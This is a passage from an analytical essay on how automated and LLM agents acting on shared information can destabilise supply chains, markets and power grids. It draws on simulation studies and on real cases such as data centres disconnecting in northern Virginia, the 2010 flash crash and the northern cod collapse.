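| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | −14% |

Like the students, the agents still neglected beer on its way when they had the shared data.

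Jiang and colleagues also tried teams in which one agent used a stronger reasoning model than the other three. When agents could see only their own stock, a stronger model placed anywhere above the retailer lowered its own costs but raised the costs of the whole chain. In this game, at least, this no longer happened when all the agents could see one another's stocks.

The two versions also differed in their instructions. Agents with shared data were told to use it "to make globally optimal decisions", whereas the others were told to decide solely on their local information. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a change in what the agents were trying to achieve.

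*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested 11 models, none of them a reasoning model. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini showed a clear reduction in variance. Llama 3.3 70B may be a third, but the paper's text and tables disagree about it. The paper required a result that chance would produce less than 1% of the time, a strict standard that none of the three student experiments would have met.

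For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the tests suggest that shared data made orders more variable at every position in the chain. With GPT-4, orders from the retailer and wholesaler became steadier, but those from the distributor and factory sometimes varied wildly. Among the students, the distributor and factory had gained the most.

DeepSeek-V3, which both studies tested, benefited greatly from shared data in the games of Jiang and colleagues, but in those of Zhang and colleagues only the retailers it played clearly benefited. The games differed in length and prompts, so it is hard to say why. The difference means that nobody should assume an LLM agent will make good use of shared data without testing it in the set-up where it will be used.

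### A price war among well-informed buyers

Shoppers who compare more sellers should pay lower prices, but in the market that Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated in *Agent Bazaar*, more information seemed to ruin the sellers.

Five firms, run by LLM agents, sold one product for 365 days. Each firm started with $500 and paid $1 for every unit it bought, plus $2 a day in overheads. An average of 30 simulated buyers arrived each day. Each buyer compared one, three or five sellers, picked at random, and bought from the cheapest. A firm that ran out of cash closed for good.

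When buyers compared three sellers, 87% of firms went bankrupt with Gemini 3 Flash, 67% with GPT 5.4 and 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Karten and colleagues then told some or all of the firms to keep their prices above cost, whatever their rivals did. When all five firms had this instruction and buyers compared three sellers, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell to 7%. But when buyers compared all five sellers, the rate stayed above 65% for every model, even if every firm had the instruction.

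Karten and colleagues conclude that greater price visibility makes firms undercut one another more. A simpler mechanism may also be at work, based on the arithmetic of the buyers' choices. If the five firms charge slightly different prices and have plenty of stock, their average daily sales are as follows.

| Sellers each buyer compares | Cheapest firm | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
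| One | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Three | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Five | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A buyer who sees only one seller cannot respond to price. When all 30 buyers see all five sellers, they act on the same price ranking and go to the same firm, so a firm that charges one cent more than the cheapest sells nothing that day. Keeping its price above cost does not help that firm, because it has no customers.

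### Is a bankruptcy a failure of the market?

Karten and colleagues call this scenario "The Crash", but their results don't support such a strong description. They ran each setting only three times, so a bankruptcy rate of 0.87 means that 13 of 15 firms went bankrupt. Those 15 results are not independent, because the firms in each run share a market and one firm's price war can bankrupt the others. The difference between Gemini and Sonnet is large enough to take seriously, but smaller differences may well be noise. For example, GPT's bankruptcy rate was higher when three of the five firms were told to hold their prices than when none were.

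Some bankruptcies were also close to inevitable. If five firms sell six units each, they must charge at least $1.33 to cover their overheads. A firm that sells at its unit cost of $1 loses $2 a day and would use up its $500 in 250 days. The simulation also taxed cash at 5%. If the tax applied every day, as the formula for profit implies, a firm selling at cost would go bankrupt on day 51.

In ordinary competition, firms leave a market that cannot support them all. One firm could have served all 30 buyers with overheads of $2 a day, whereas five firms needed $10, so the closures saved resources. High prices hurt buyers afterwards, because the surviving firms had little or no competition. The average price at the end was 3.42 times unit cost with Gemini and 3.69 times with GPT. In a real market, prices like these would attract new sellers unless something kept them out, but the simulated market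 had no newcomers.

The stable market wasn't cheap for buyers either. Sonnet's firms ended up charging 1.94 times unit cost, about 45% more than five firms needed to charge to cover their overheads. That is well below the prices in the other markets after the bankruptcies, but buyers there had paid low prices on some days during the price war. Working out which market was better for buyers would require adding up what they paid over the whole year. If sellers keep prices high by holding back from competition, they are also moving towards the opposite failure, collusion by pricing algorithms.

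Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on the simulated market. During training the survival rate rose from 21% to 87%, and the price settled near $2. Survival among the untrained firms that competed with the trained ones also rose, from 0% to 68%. These rivals were all fixed copies of the original model, so they could not learn to undercut a firm that held its price. A rival that learned to charge $1.95 would take most of that firm's customers.

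The trained model came first of 20 on the paper's Economic Alignment Score, with 0.79 out of 1, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and 0.38 for GPT. The score averages four terms: low bankruptcy combined with steady prices, resistance to fraud in a separate market, profit, and "welfare", which is the market's survival rate. None measures how much buyers pay. Five firms that all charged a steady $10 would do very well on every term except resistance to fraud if buyers had to accept that price. The score therefore fails as a proxy for a healthy market once sellers can raise it at their customers' expense.

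### Information that agents do not use

An agent may also make little use of helpful information. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market where LLM agents acted for customers and for businesses such as Mexican restaurants. A customer might want empanadas and free parking. The customer's agent does not know which restaurants offer both, and the restaurants do not know the customer's budget, so the agents search, exchange messages and make proposals until the customer's agent accepts a proposal and pays.

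Easy conversation of this kind should bring out facts that no website lists. With ideal search, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare. But their performance fell sharply at larger scale, and every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding quickly gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

An agent that accepts the first reasonable offer gains nothing from later ones, however good they are. Businesses would notice that a restaurant could win more customers with a program that replies faster than with better food. Once every restaurant had such a program, none would have an advantage. Giving the agents more offers to read would not fix this. A marketplace could instead hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together in random order, so that replying quickly gave no advantage.

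Buyers in the second market that Karten and colleagues simulated did somewhat better. One dishonest agent sold poor used cars under several names, which made up as many as nine of the 12 sellers. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the ratings of the dishonest names fell to 0.4–0.5 out of 1. Buyers did not use this gap systematically, yet the nine dishonest names took only 10–17% of the revenue. Buyers protected themselves partly by buying less, making about ten bids a round when three of the sellers were dishonest and about six when nine were.

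### A thousand cars and one cheap hour

Electricity is the clearest case of harm from an accurate signal that everybody uses well. Suppose 1,000 electric cars each need 14 kWh overnight, and each charger draws 7 kW, so charging takes two hours. The supplier announces that electricity will be cheapest from two o'clock, and every car's charging program uses the same prices and starts then. Together the cars draw 7 megawatts (MW). If they had spread the same 14,000 kWh evenly over seven hours, they would have drawn 2 MW.

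Each program responded correctly to the prices it received. The supplier calculated those prices before the cars responded to them, and probably chose a low price for two o'clock because hardly anybody was using electricity then. If 7 MW is more than the local cables and transformers can carry, the network's owner has to replace them, and all its customers share the bill. Each car owner saves a little on electricity and pays only a tiny part of that cost.

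In a field experiment with electric-car owners, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, 2024) found that a tariff with cheaper off-peak hours moved charging into those hours, as intended. But so many cars then charged at once that the new peaks were larger than the old ones and overloaded local equipment more often. When a central system scheduled the charging instead, the problem went away.

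### Prices that chase demand

A supplier could try to prevent this by updating the price as demand changes. If too many cars start charging at two, the price for that hour rises and some switch to another hour. But if they all respond to the new price by switching to three, demand peaks at three instead.

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2012) analysed this feedback in *Volatility of Power Grids Under Real-Time Pricing*. In their model, consumers pay the wholesale price as it changes, so price and demand affect each other. The more strongly consumers respond to price relative to producers, the more widely prices can swing, and eventually the system can become unstable.

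In a simplified example, producers supply an extra 10 MW for each £1 rise in the price, and households decide how much power to use based on the last price they saw. One day the price is £8 too high.

- If households use 5 MW less for each £1, they use 40 MW too little, and the next price is £4 too low. The price after that is £2 too high, and the swings die out.
- If households use 12 MW less for each £1, they use 96 MW too little, and the next price is £9.60 too low. The price after that is £11.52 too high, and the swings keep growing.

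In the second case the households are more responsive, which is usually what an electricity company wants. Programs that check the price every few minutes respond more strongly and closer together in time than people who have to walk to the washing machine, so chargers, home batteries and AI agents could all push a grid towards the second case.

Slower reactions would help. If the more responsive households moved their demand only halfway towards the level implied by the last price, the £8 error would shrink to 80p at the next step and 8p at the one after. The Beer Game players who closed only part of a gap in their stock each week made their supply chains more stable in much the same way.

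### Spreading the load

The simplest remedy for the cars is to stagger their starts. If each car started at a random moment in the first five hours of a seven-hour night, about 400 would be charging at the busiest times, drawing about 2.8 MW. The cars would not need to communicate, but the random delays have to be long enough. Great Britain's 2021 rules require new home and workplace chargers to delay each start by a random period, normally up to ten minutes. This softens the jump in demand when a cheap period begins. It would do little to lower the peak in this example, because each car charges for two hours, so all thousand would still overlap and reach 7 MW after ten minutes.

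Slower charging works even better. A car that draws 2 kW for seven hours gets the same 14 kWh, and 1,000 such cars draw exactly 2 MW.

Both remedies cost the owner money if two o'clock is the cheapest time, so an owner who can switch them off has a reason to do so. The supplier could remove that reason by charging one low price all night, and have chargers stagger their starts by default. It could also pay owners to let it choose the charging times, provided every car is ready by morning. An owner who needs the car at three in the morning would have to be able to override the schedule, and a few hundred owners could do that without much harm.

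### Would it still be useful if everyone acted on it?

Information about the state of a system can calm the system, as the stock chart does in the Beer Game, or upset it, as the price of electricity can. A better test than what the information describes is how useful it remains when everyone acts on it.

A distributor who learns that the retailer is short of beer can prepare for larger orders without making the information any less useful to the factory. The players are also at different points in the chain, so they respond to the same chart in different ways. The cheap hour, by contrast, becomes less useful with every car that starts charging in it. The same is true of the new road in Braess's paradox, which saves a driver time only while most of the others stay off it.

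By this test, inventory data can be dangerous too. Nobody in the Beer Game competes for beer, because each supplier has only one customer. If several retailers shared a supplier and could all see that it was running out, each would have a reason to exaggerate its order, as in the shortage game that Lee and colleagues analysed. The supplier could still share the data safely if it allocated scarce goods in proportion to past sales.

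A common signal does not always do harm. In Hayek's example, everyone who uses tin sees the same higher price, and the result is good. But their responses differ in size and timing, because some manufacturers can switch to another metal within days, others need a year to redesign a product, and some cannot do without tin at all. A thousand chargers with the same program and the same clock lack that variety, as would a thousand purchasing agents that were copies of one model.

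The grid operator therefore has a better option than hiding its prices. It could ask each car for a provisional charging plan, add up the plans, publish new prices based on the total, and repeat. If only some of the cars revised their plans in each round, the prices and plans could settle before anyone plugged in. Each car would then be responding to the others' plans, which the original prices did not reflect.

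## How often does this happen outside simulations?

Many data centres in northern Virginia have disconnected from the grid at the same moment, the reverse of the hypothetical thousand cars that all start charging at two o'clock. Such cases show that separate agents can endanger a real system they share. It is much harder to say how often this happens, because people investigate disasters but rarely record the days when everything worked.

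### Data centres that left the grid together

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a high-voltage line and caused a short circuit. Because many such faults clear quickly, the line's controls automatically tried to switch it back on, and each attempt caused another dip in voltage. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, counted six faults in 82 seconds in its *Incident Review*. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protective equipment handled all of them correctly. Yet the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres, even though the utilities had not disconnected any of it.

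The data centres had disconnected themselves. When the voltage dips, a data centre switches to batteries or a generator, and many sites switch back as soon as the voltage recovers. But some sites also count the dips, and after three within a minute they stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. That evening the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW left the grid and did not return for hours.

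A sudden drop in demand leaves a grid with too much power, which raises its frequency and voltage. In this event, the frequency rose from 60 hertz to 60.047, and the voltage reached 7% above its nominal level before operators brought it down. NERC judged that neither rise threatened the grid.

A larger incident followed on 22 July 2026, when another line failed in northern Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, lost about 3,800 MW of demand, nearly 4% of its total. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected first. This raised the voltage, and other data centres responded by taking a further 1,099 MW off the grid. (The two figures add up to slightly more than the net fall that PJM measured.) PJM cut generation to match and restored the balance within nine minutes, while the standards allow 30.

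Each data centre was protecting its own service, much as the households in the energy reserve did. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer giving his own views, explains the incentive in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. Switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, whereas losing a rack of computers is very expensive, so designers set the equipment to switch early. Power stations then have to cut their output at once, and everyone else on the grid bears the risk. The explanation based on omitted costs fits well here because that risk is an externality.

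Two other things made the events worse. Companies had copied the same designs from site to site, so thousands of devices reacted to one dip in the same way. Nobody had coordinated the data centres' counters with the line's repeated attempts to restart. NERC (2026) found that grid planners' studies had not predicted the losses.

Better information would fix part of this. Savalia wants utilities to publish how their lines restart, so that data centres can allow for it. He also wants data centres to abandon counters that keep whole sites off the grid for hours. But staying connected through a dip lets the disturbance reach further into the building, and some sites would need design changes that take years. Much of the benefit would go to other users of the grid, so an owner has little reason to pay for the changes unless a rule or contract requires them.

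### From requests to rules

NERC first sent recommendations to grid companies in September 2025. Their replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. In May, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) set out seven measures, such as collecting each site's protection settings and testing a site before it starts operating. Grid companies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for doing nothing.

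The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, then asked for enforceable standards. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued six days before the July event, gave NERC until 31 December to file them. In October, Patel's *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (2026) reported that the proposed standards were on their way to NERC's board. In November, NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

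NERC's first standards will leave out the most important requirement, which is how deep and how long a dip a data centre must ride through. PJM said in August that it expected NERC to add this in 2027. Texas has had its own requirement since 1 August 2026, and PJM (2026) has asked FERC to approve rules that would keep data centres connected during disturbances on its grid.

Wind and solar farms went through the same sequence. Their equipment used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and PJM approved voluntary guidelines in 2019. Savalia notes that mandatory standards eventually followed. By Ostrom's principles, the voluntary stage was weak because it had no penalties and little monitoring. In its May alert, NERC tried to improve monitoring by asking grid companies to install recorders at data centres.

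### California's electricity crisis

Data centres put the grid at risk by protecting their equipment, but power companies pursuing profit did more lasting damage in California in 2000 and 2001. The state had recently opened its wholesale electricity market to competition. Its large utilities bought most of their power at daily market prices but had to sell it to most customers at frozen rates. When wholesale prices soared in the summer of 2000, the utilities lost money on every unit they sold. The largest, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, and the state had several days of rolling blackouts that year.

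The economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak estimated in 2002 how much of the price rise came from market power, or sellers' ability to push the price above the competitive level. They compared what buyers paid with what electricity would have cost if every company had offered its power at the cost of producing it. Spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000.

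| Cause of the increase | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Higher production costs | 21% | $1.5 billion |
| Higher competitive profits of cheaper plants | 20% | $1.4 billion |
| Market power | 59% | $4.1 billion |

The middle row reflects how a competitive market sets prices. The most expensive plant in use sets the price for everyone, so when that plant's costs rise, cheaper plants earn more, even if no company tries to push the price up.

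Other economists disputed the figure in the last row. Scott Harvey and William Hogan argued that calculations of this kind leave out real limits on how plants can run, and so may count unavoidable costs as market power. Costs and demand certainly contributed. It was a dry year, so dams produced less electricity, and natural gas and pollution permits became more expensive. Because retail rates were frozen, most households also had no reason to use less power as it became scarce.

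Defenders of markets can explain this crisis without giving up their theory. They can blame sellers who could move the price and customers who never saw it, and there is independent evidence for both failures. Manheim's electricity example of a failed proxy also comes from this crisis. He describes Enron's timing of maintenance as legal, but three Enron traders later pleaded guilty to charges over other schemes they used during the crisis.

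### The flash crash and the $23 million book

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official inquiry, by two US financial regulators, focused on one large sale. An investment company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track the American share market, together worth about $4.1 billion. It set its program a target of selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however short the time.

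The program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, since heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy. That afternoon, fast automated traders bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. Their trades increased the volume, and because the program sold in proportion to volume, it sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

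The exchange's safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Some individual shares still traded at absurd prices, as low as a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled many of those trades. The market recovered the same afternoon, so it did not collapse in the sense defined earlier.

The fast traders' share of the blame is less clear. Andrei Kirilenko and three colleagues examined every trade in the contracts that day and on the three days before, and reported in 2017 that the fastest traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises later research as finding that these programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. A strategy that works on ordinary days can therefore add to a crash without changing. Navinder Sarao, a British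 trader, later admitted fraudulently placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, though experts dispute how much difference they made.

The two pricing programs that Michael Eisen noticed on Amazon did far less harm. In April 2011, he found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on the genetics of fruit flies, priced at more than $1.7 million and $2.1 million. He worked out that once a day, one seller set its price to 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then raised its own to about 1.27 times the first seller's new price. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93. Somebody evidently noticed then, and one price dropped to about $106.

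Eisen guessed that the seller with the higher price did not own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if anyone placed an order. Both pricing rules made some commercial sense, but neither had an upper limit. Buyers lost very little because they could still get a used copy for about $35. If the same thing had happened to a medicine with two sellers and no substitute, people might have gone without it.

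### Orders for things nobody needed

Cisco, which makes equipment for computer networks, could not keep up with demand in 2000. According to press reports, some customers ordered more than they needed or placed the same order with several suppliers, as in the shortage game. Cisco built up its stocks and committed to buying more parts. Its sales then fell by 30% from one quarter to the next, and in May 2001 it reported an inventory write-down of about $2.25 billion.

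Inflated orders are only part of the explanation. The internet and telecommunications boom ended at the same time, and many of Cisco's customers ran out of money, though they had probably meant to use much of what they ordered. Accounts of the case seldom separate duplicate orders from real demand that disappeared, so while it is good evidence that the shortage game occurs, we can't learn much from it about the size of the effect.

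Delays played a large part in the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in the spring of 2020 because they expected a long slump. Chip factories gave the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics, which people working from home were buying in large numbers. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, the carmakers had to wait, because a chip takes months to make and a new factory takes years to build. A fire at a Japanese chip plant and a winter storm in Texas then cut supply further.

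Much of the demand behind the 2021 chip shortage was real, although chip executives complained that some buyers were hoarding. The US Department of Commerce surveyed companies and found that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. If hoarding had been the main cause of the shortage, these buyers should have had large stocks. They also reported that demand was about 17% higher than in 2019. Inflated orders may still have made the shortage worse, and they probably added to the later glut of some chips.

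### The northern cod

The collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador looks like a clear example of Hardin's tragedy of the commons. Foreign fleets took enormous catches in the 1960s, the stock shrank, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992. About 30,000 people lost their jobs. Canada did not lift the ban on full commercial fishing until 2024, and then set a small quota.

However, access to the fishery was restricted when it collapsed. Canada had taken control of waters up to 200 miles from its coast in 1977, and government scientists assessed the stock each year so that ministers could limit the catch. For much of the 1980s the scientists greatly overestimated the number of cod. They relied partly on how much commercial trawlers caught per hour, which stayed high as the stock fell because the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals and the trawlers were good at finding them.

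In the Gordon–Schaefer model, fishing slows as falling catches make it less profitable. The steady catches also prevented this slowdown, so cod remained profitable to catch until very few were left.

In 1989 the scientists realised their mistake and called for a much smaller catch. Ministers cut it by less than the scientists advised because they feared job losses. Some researchers also blame unusually cold water, though the biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers concluded in 1994 that overfishing was the main cause.

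A sole owner of the fishery who trusted the same estimates would also have overfished in the 1980s. The externality mattered more after 1989, when the danger was visible but everyone whose living depended on cod still had a reason to resist cuts. The collapse therefore supports Hardin less than its reputation suggests, and gives more support to the explanation based on poor measures.

### What ordinary supply chains do

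All these cases are famous because something went wrong. The best evidence about ordinary systems comes from bullwhip effect studies that sampled many industries or companies, whether or not they had problems.

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) looked for the effect in data on whole American industries. Wholesalers amplified the swings in demand, but retailers and most manufacturers generally did not. Manufacturers' demand was also not much more volatile than retailers'. In the Beer Game, by contrast, swings usually grow at every step up the chain.

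Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, suspected that industry totals obscured variation in individual companies' orders. If one company orders 100 units too many in a month and another orders 100 too few, the industry's total does not change, but both suppliers have a difficult month. Bray and Mendelson therefore studied 4,689 American companies from 1974 to 2008 and found that, for 65% of them, purchases from suppliers varied more than sales to customers.

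Much of the remaining disagreement concerns seasonal swings in demand. Suppose a toy company sells 100,000 toys in each of three quarters and 500,000 in the quarter before Christmas. It makes 200,000 every quarter and stores the surplus, so its production is far steadier than its sales. Suppose also that when sales are 20,000 higher than expected, it raises production by 40,000. Its production then rises by twice the unexpected increase in sales, but a researcher who includes the seasonal swings will still conclude that the company smooths demand. The results change a great deal when researchers remove the seasonal swings.

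| | Sample | Share that amplify demand |
|---|---|---|
| Cachon and colleagues, seasons included | 75 industries | 52% |
| Cachon and colleagues, seasons removed | 75 industries | 81% |
| Bray and Mendelson, company average in each industry, seasons included | 31 industries | 84% |
| Bray and Mendelson, company average in each industry, seasons removed | 31 industries | 97% |

Measures with and without seasonal variation are both useful. Unpredictable changes in orders hurt a supplier most, because it can prepare for a rush that comes every December. Removing seasonal variation isolates some of those unpredictable changes. But the supplier still needs enough machines and workers for its busiest month, and a customer that spreads its orders over the year saves it that expense.

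The effect is also smaller in companies than in the laboratory. In Sterman's games, the variance of orders grew 5.5-fold over the three steps from retailer to factory, or about 77% a step. Among the companies that Bray and Mendelson studied, the average amplification was 15.8% of the variability in demand and the median was 6.7%. The comparison is rough, partly because quarterly data do not show swings that last only a few weeks. The average amplification fell by a third between 1974–1994 and 1995–2008.

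Panic explains only part of the amplification. Bray and Mendelson traced 30% of it to changes in demand that companies had known about for at least nine months, whereas a Beer Game player reacts to last week's orders. *In search of intra-industry bullwhips* (Jin, DeHoratius and Schmidt, 2017) examined whether the swings arise in shipping, manufacturing or ordering.

A company that amplifies demand may not be making a mistake either. In Bray and Mendelson's model, the best policy amplifies demand when running short or holding too much stock costs a lot compared with changing the rate of production, and when surprises in demand tend to come in runs. *Production Smoothing and the Bullwhip Effect* found the bullwhip effect in 99% of the 162 car models it examined, with production on average 2.2 times as variable as sales. Yet for 75% of the models, manufacturers had also made production at least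 5% steadier than it would have been if changing the rate cost nothing. The 65% is therefore not a failure rate, because it includes companies that made sensible trade-offs. To find the failures among them, researchers would also need to know how much the swings cost everyone else in the chain.

### Why a list of failures gives no rate

A list of collapsed fisheries, however long, can't show how often shared fisheries collapse without a count of those that survived. If a researcher finds 20 collapses, the rate is 80% if there were 25 shared fisheries in total, but only 1% if there were 2,000.

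Case studies of supply chains have this problem. Researchers have described the bullwhip effect in pasta, soup, frozen dinners, toys and groceries, but as Bray and Mendelson point out, someone who writes a case study of the effect will choose a company that has it. We would learn little even from one fairly chosen company, because companies differ so much. In Bray and Mendelson's sample, only 24% of companies had an amplification between half and twice the average.

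A broader count comes from a 2025 review of 2,570 fish stocks, in which the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization classed about 35% as overfished. These stocks were below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, but most had not collapsed as the northern cod did. The count covers every cause of overfishing, from open access to poor estimates, so it doesn't show how often selfish choices alone were responsible.

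The figures for data centres don't give a rate, because they leave out the faults during which data centres stayed connected. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC recorded two occasions in 2025 when data centres cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW, and many more of over 100 MW. Utility Dive gives NERC's figures for two events that February as 1,800 MW and 428 MW. The frequency also depends on location. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* described such problems as only "faint signals" in the Texas grid that year, whereas northern Virginia has an unusual concentration of data centres.

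Known cases can also understate the problem. Starvation often leaves no record, unlike collapses, which attract inquiries. A diner who fails to get a table, for example, does not know that one stood empty. Savalia notes that a data centre's log records a switch to batteries as a success, even when thousands of simultaneous switches have disturbed the grid. Past figures can go out of date quickly, as the largest loss of data-centre demand on PJM's grid more than doubled between 2024 and 2026.

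None of these cases involved an LLM agent. The data centres' switches, the investment company's selling program and the booksellers' pricing programs all followed fixed rules, and people made most of the decisions about chips, power plants and cod. Even complete counts would not give a failure rate for LLM agents that trade or manage stock.

Calculating a useful rate requires records of uneventful days as well. The recorders that NERC wants at data centres would run continuously and capture more detail during disturbances. If grid companies kept the records from every fault, they could count how often data centres stayed connected as well as how often they disconnected. An online marketplace could keep similar records for LLM agents by logging every trading period, including those in which nothing goes wrong.
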